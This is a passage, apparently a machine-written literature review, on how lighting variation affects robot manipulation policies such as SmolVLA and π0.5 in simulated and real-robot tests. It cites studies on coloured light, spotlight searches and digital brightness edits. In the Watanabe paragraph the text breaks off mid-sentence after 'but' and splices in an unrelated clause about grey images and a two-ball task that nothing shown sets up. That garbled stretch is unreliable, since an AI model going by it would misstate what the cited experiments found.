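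A good overall correlation doesn't show how much performance drops under a particular lamp, and studies disagree about how much light matters. *THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Singh and colleagues, 2024) listed lighting among the three most damaging changes in simulation. In the real-robot tests in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (Jin and colleagues, 2026), lighting had the smallest effect of the factors examined. Both findings can be true because the effect depends on the range of lamps and on the robot's training data. Simulations often cover a narrow range of lighting. The lighting test in *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026), for example, changes only the colour. Jin and colleagues add that accurate rendering needs exact shapes and measured materials, which robot simulators rarely have.

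Tests with real lamps confirm that coloured light is a serious weakness. *Physically-based Lighting Generation for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) reports 1,000 real-world attempts under six lights that the robot had not trained on. Models trained with colour jitter usually failed under red, green and blue light.

Watanabe and colleagues provide the most direct link between simulated and real light. They tried candidate spotlights from their simulated search on a real arm and kept the one that reduced its performance most. The arm had to put a single red ball in a bin, with 40 attempts per condition. Without augmentation, the spotlight cut SmolVLA's success rate from 67.5% to zero and π0.5's from 77.5% to 25.0%. With colour jitter, their success rates under the spotlight were 67.5% and 77.5%. The simulated tests therefore revealed both a real weakness and a remedy that worked on this task, but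 only grey images and the two-ball task exposed the loss of colour information.

A high score in a simulated test with one kind of light is weak evidence that a model will work under another kind. In simulation, π0.5 still succeeded 88% of the time under the worst colourless patch of light that Liu, Ruan and colleagues found. This figure is not directly comparable with the other result for π0.5, because the robots, tasks and training differed.

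Even a test on a real robot may not change the actual light. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (November 2026) describes a "Light" condition that multiplies the camera's pixel values by 0.5, both in simulation and on the physical arm. Under the simple gamma curve, this corresponds to about a fifth of the light, but like other digital edits, it doesn't move shadows or add noise. A matched test would put the same robot model in an enclosure like RoboLight's and in a digital copy of it, change the same lamps in both, and compare the losses in performance.
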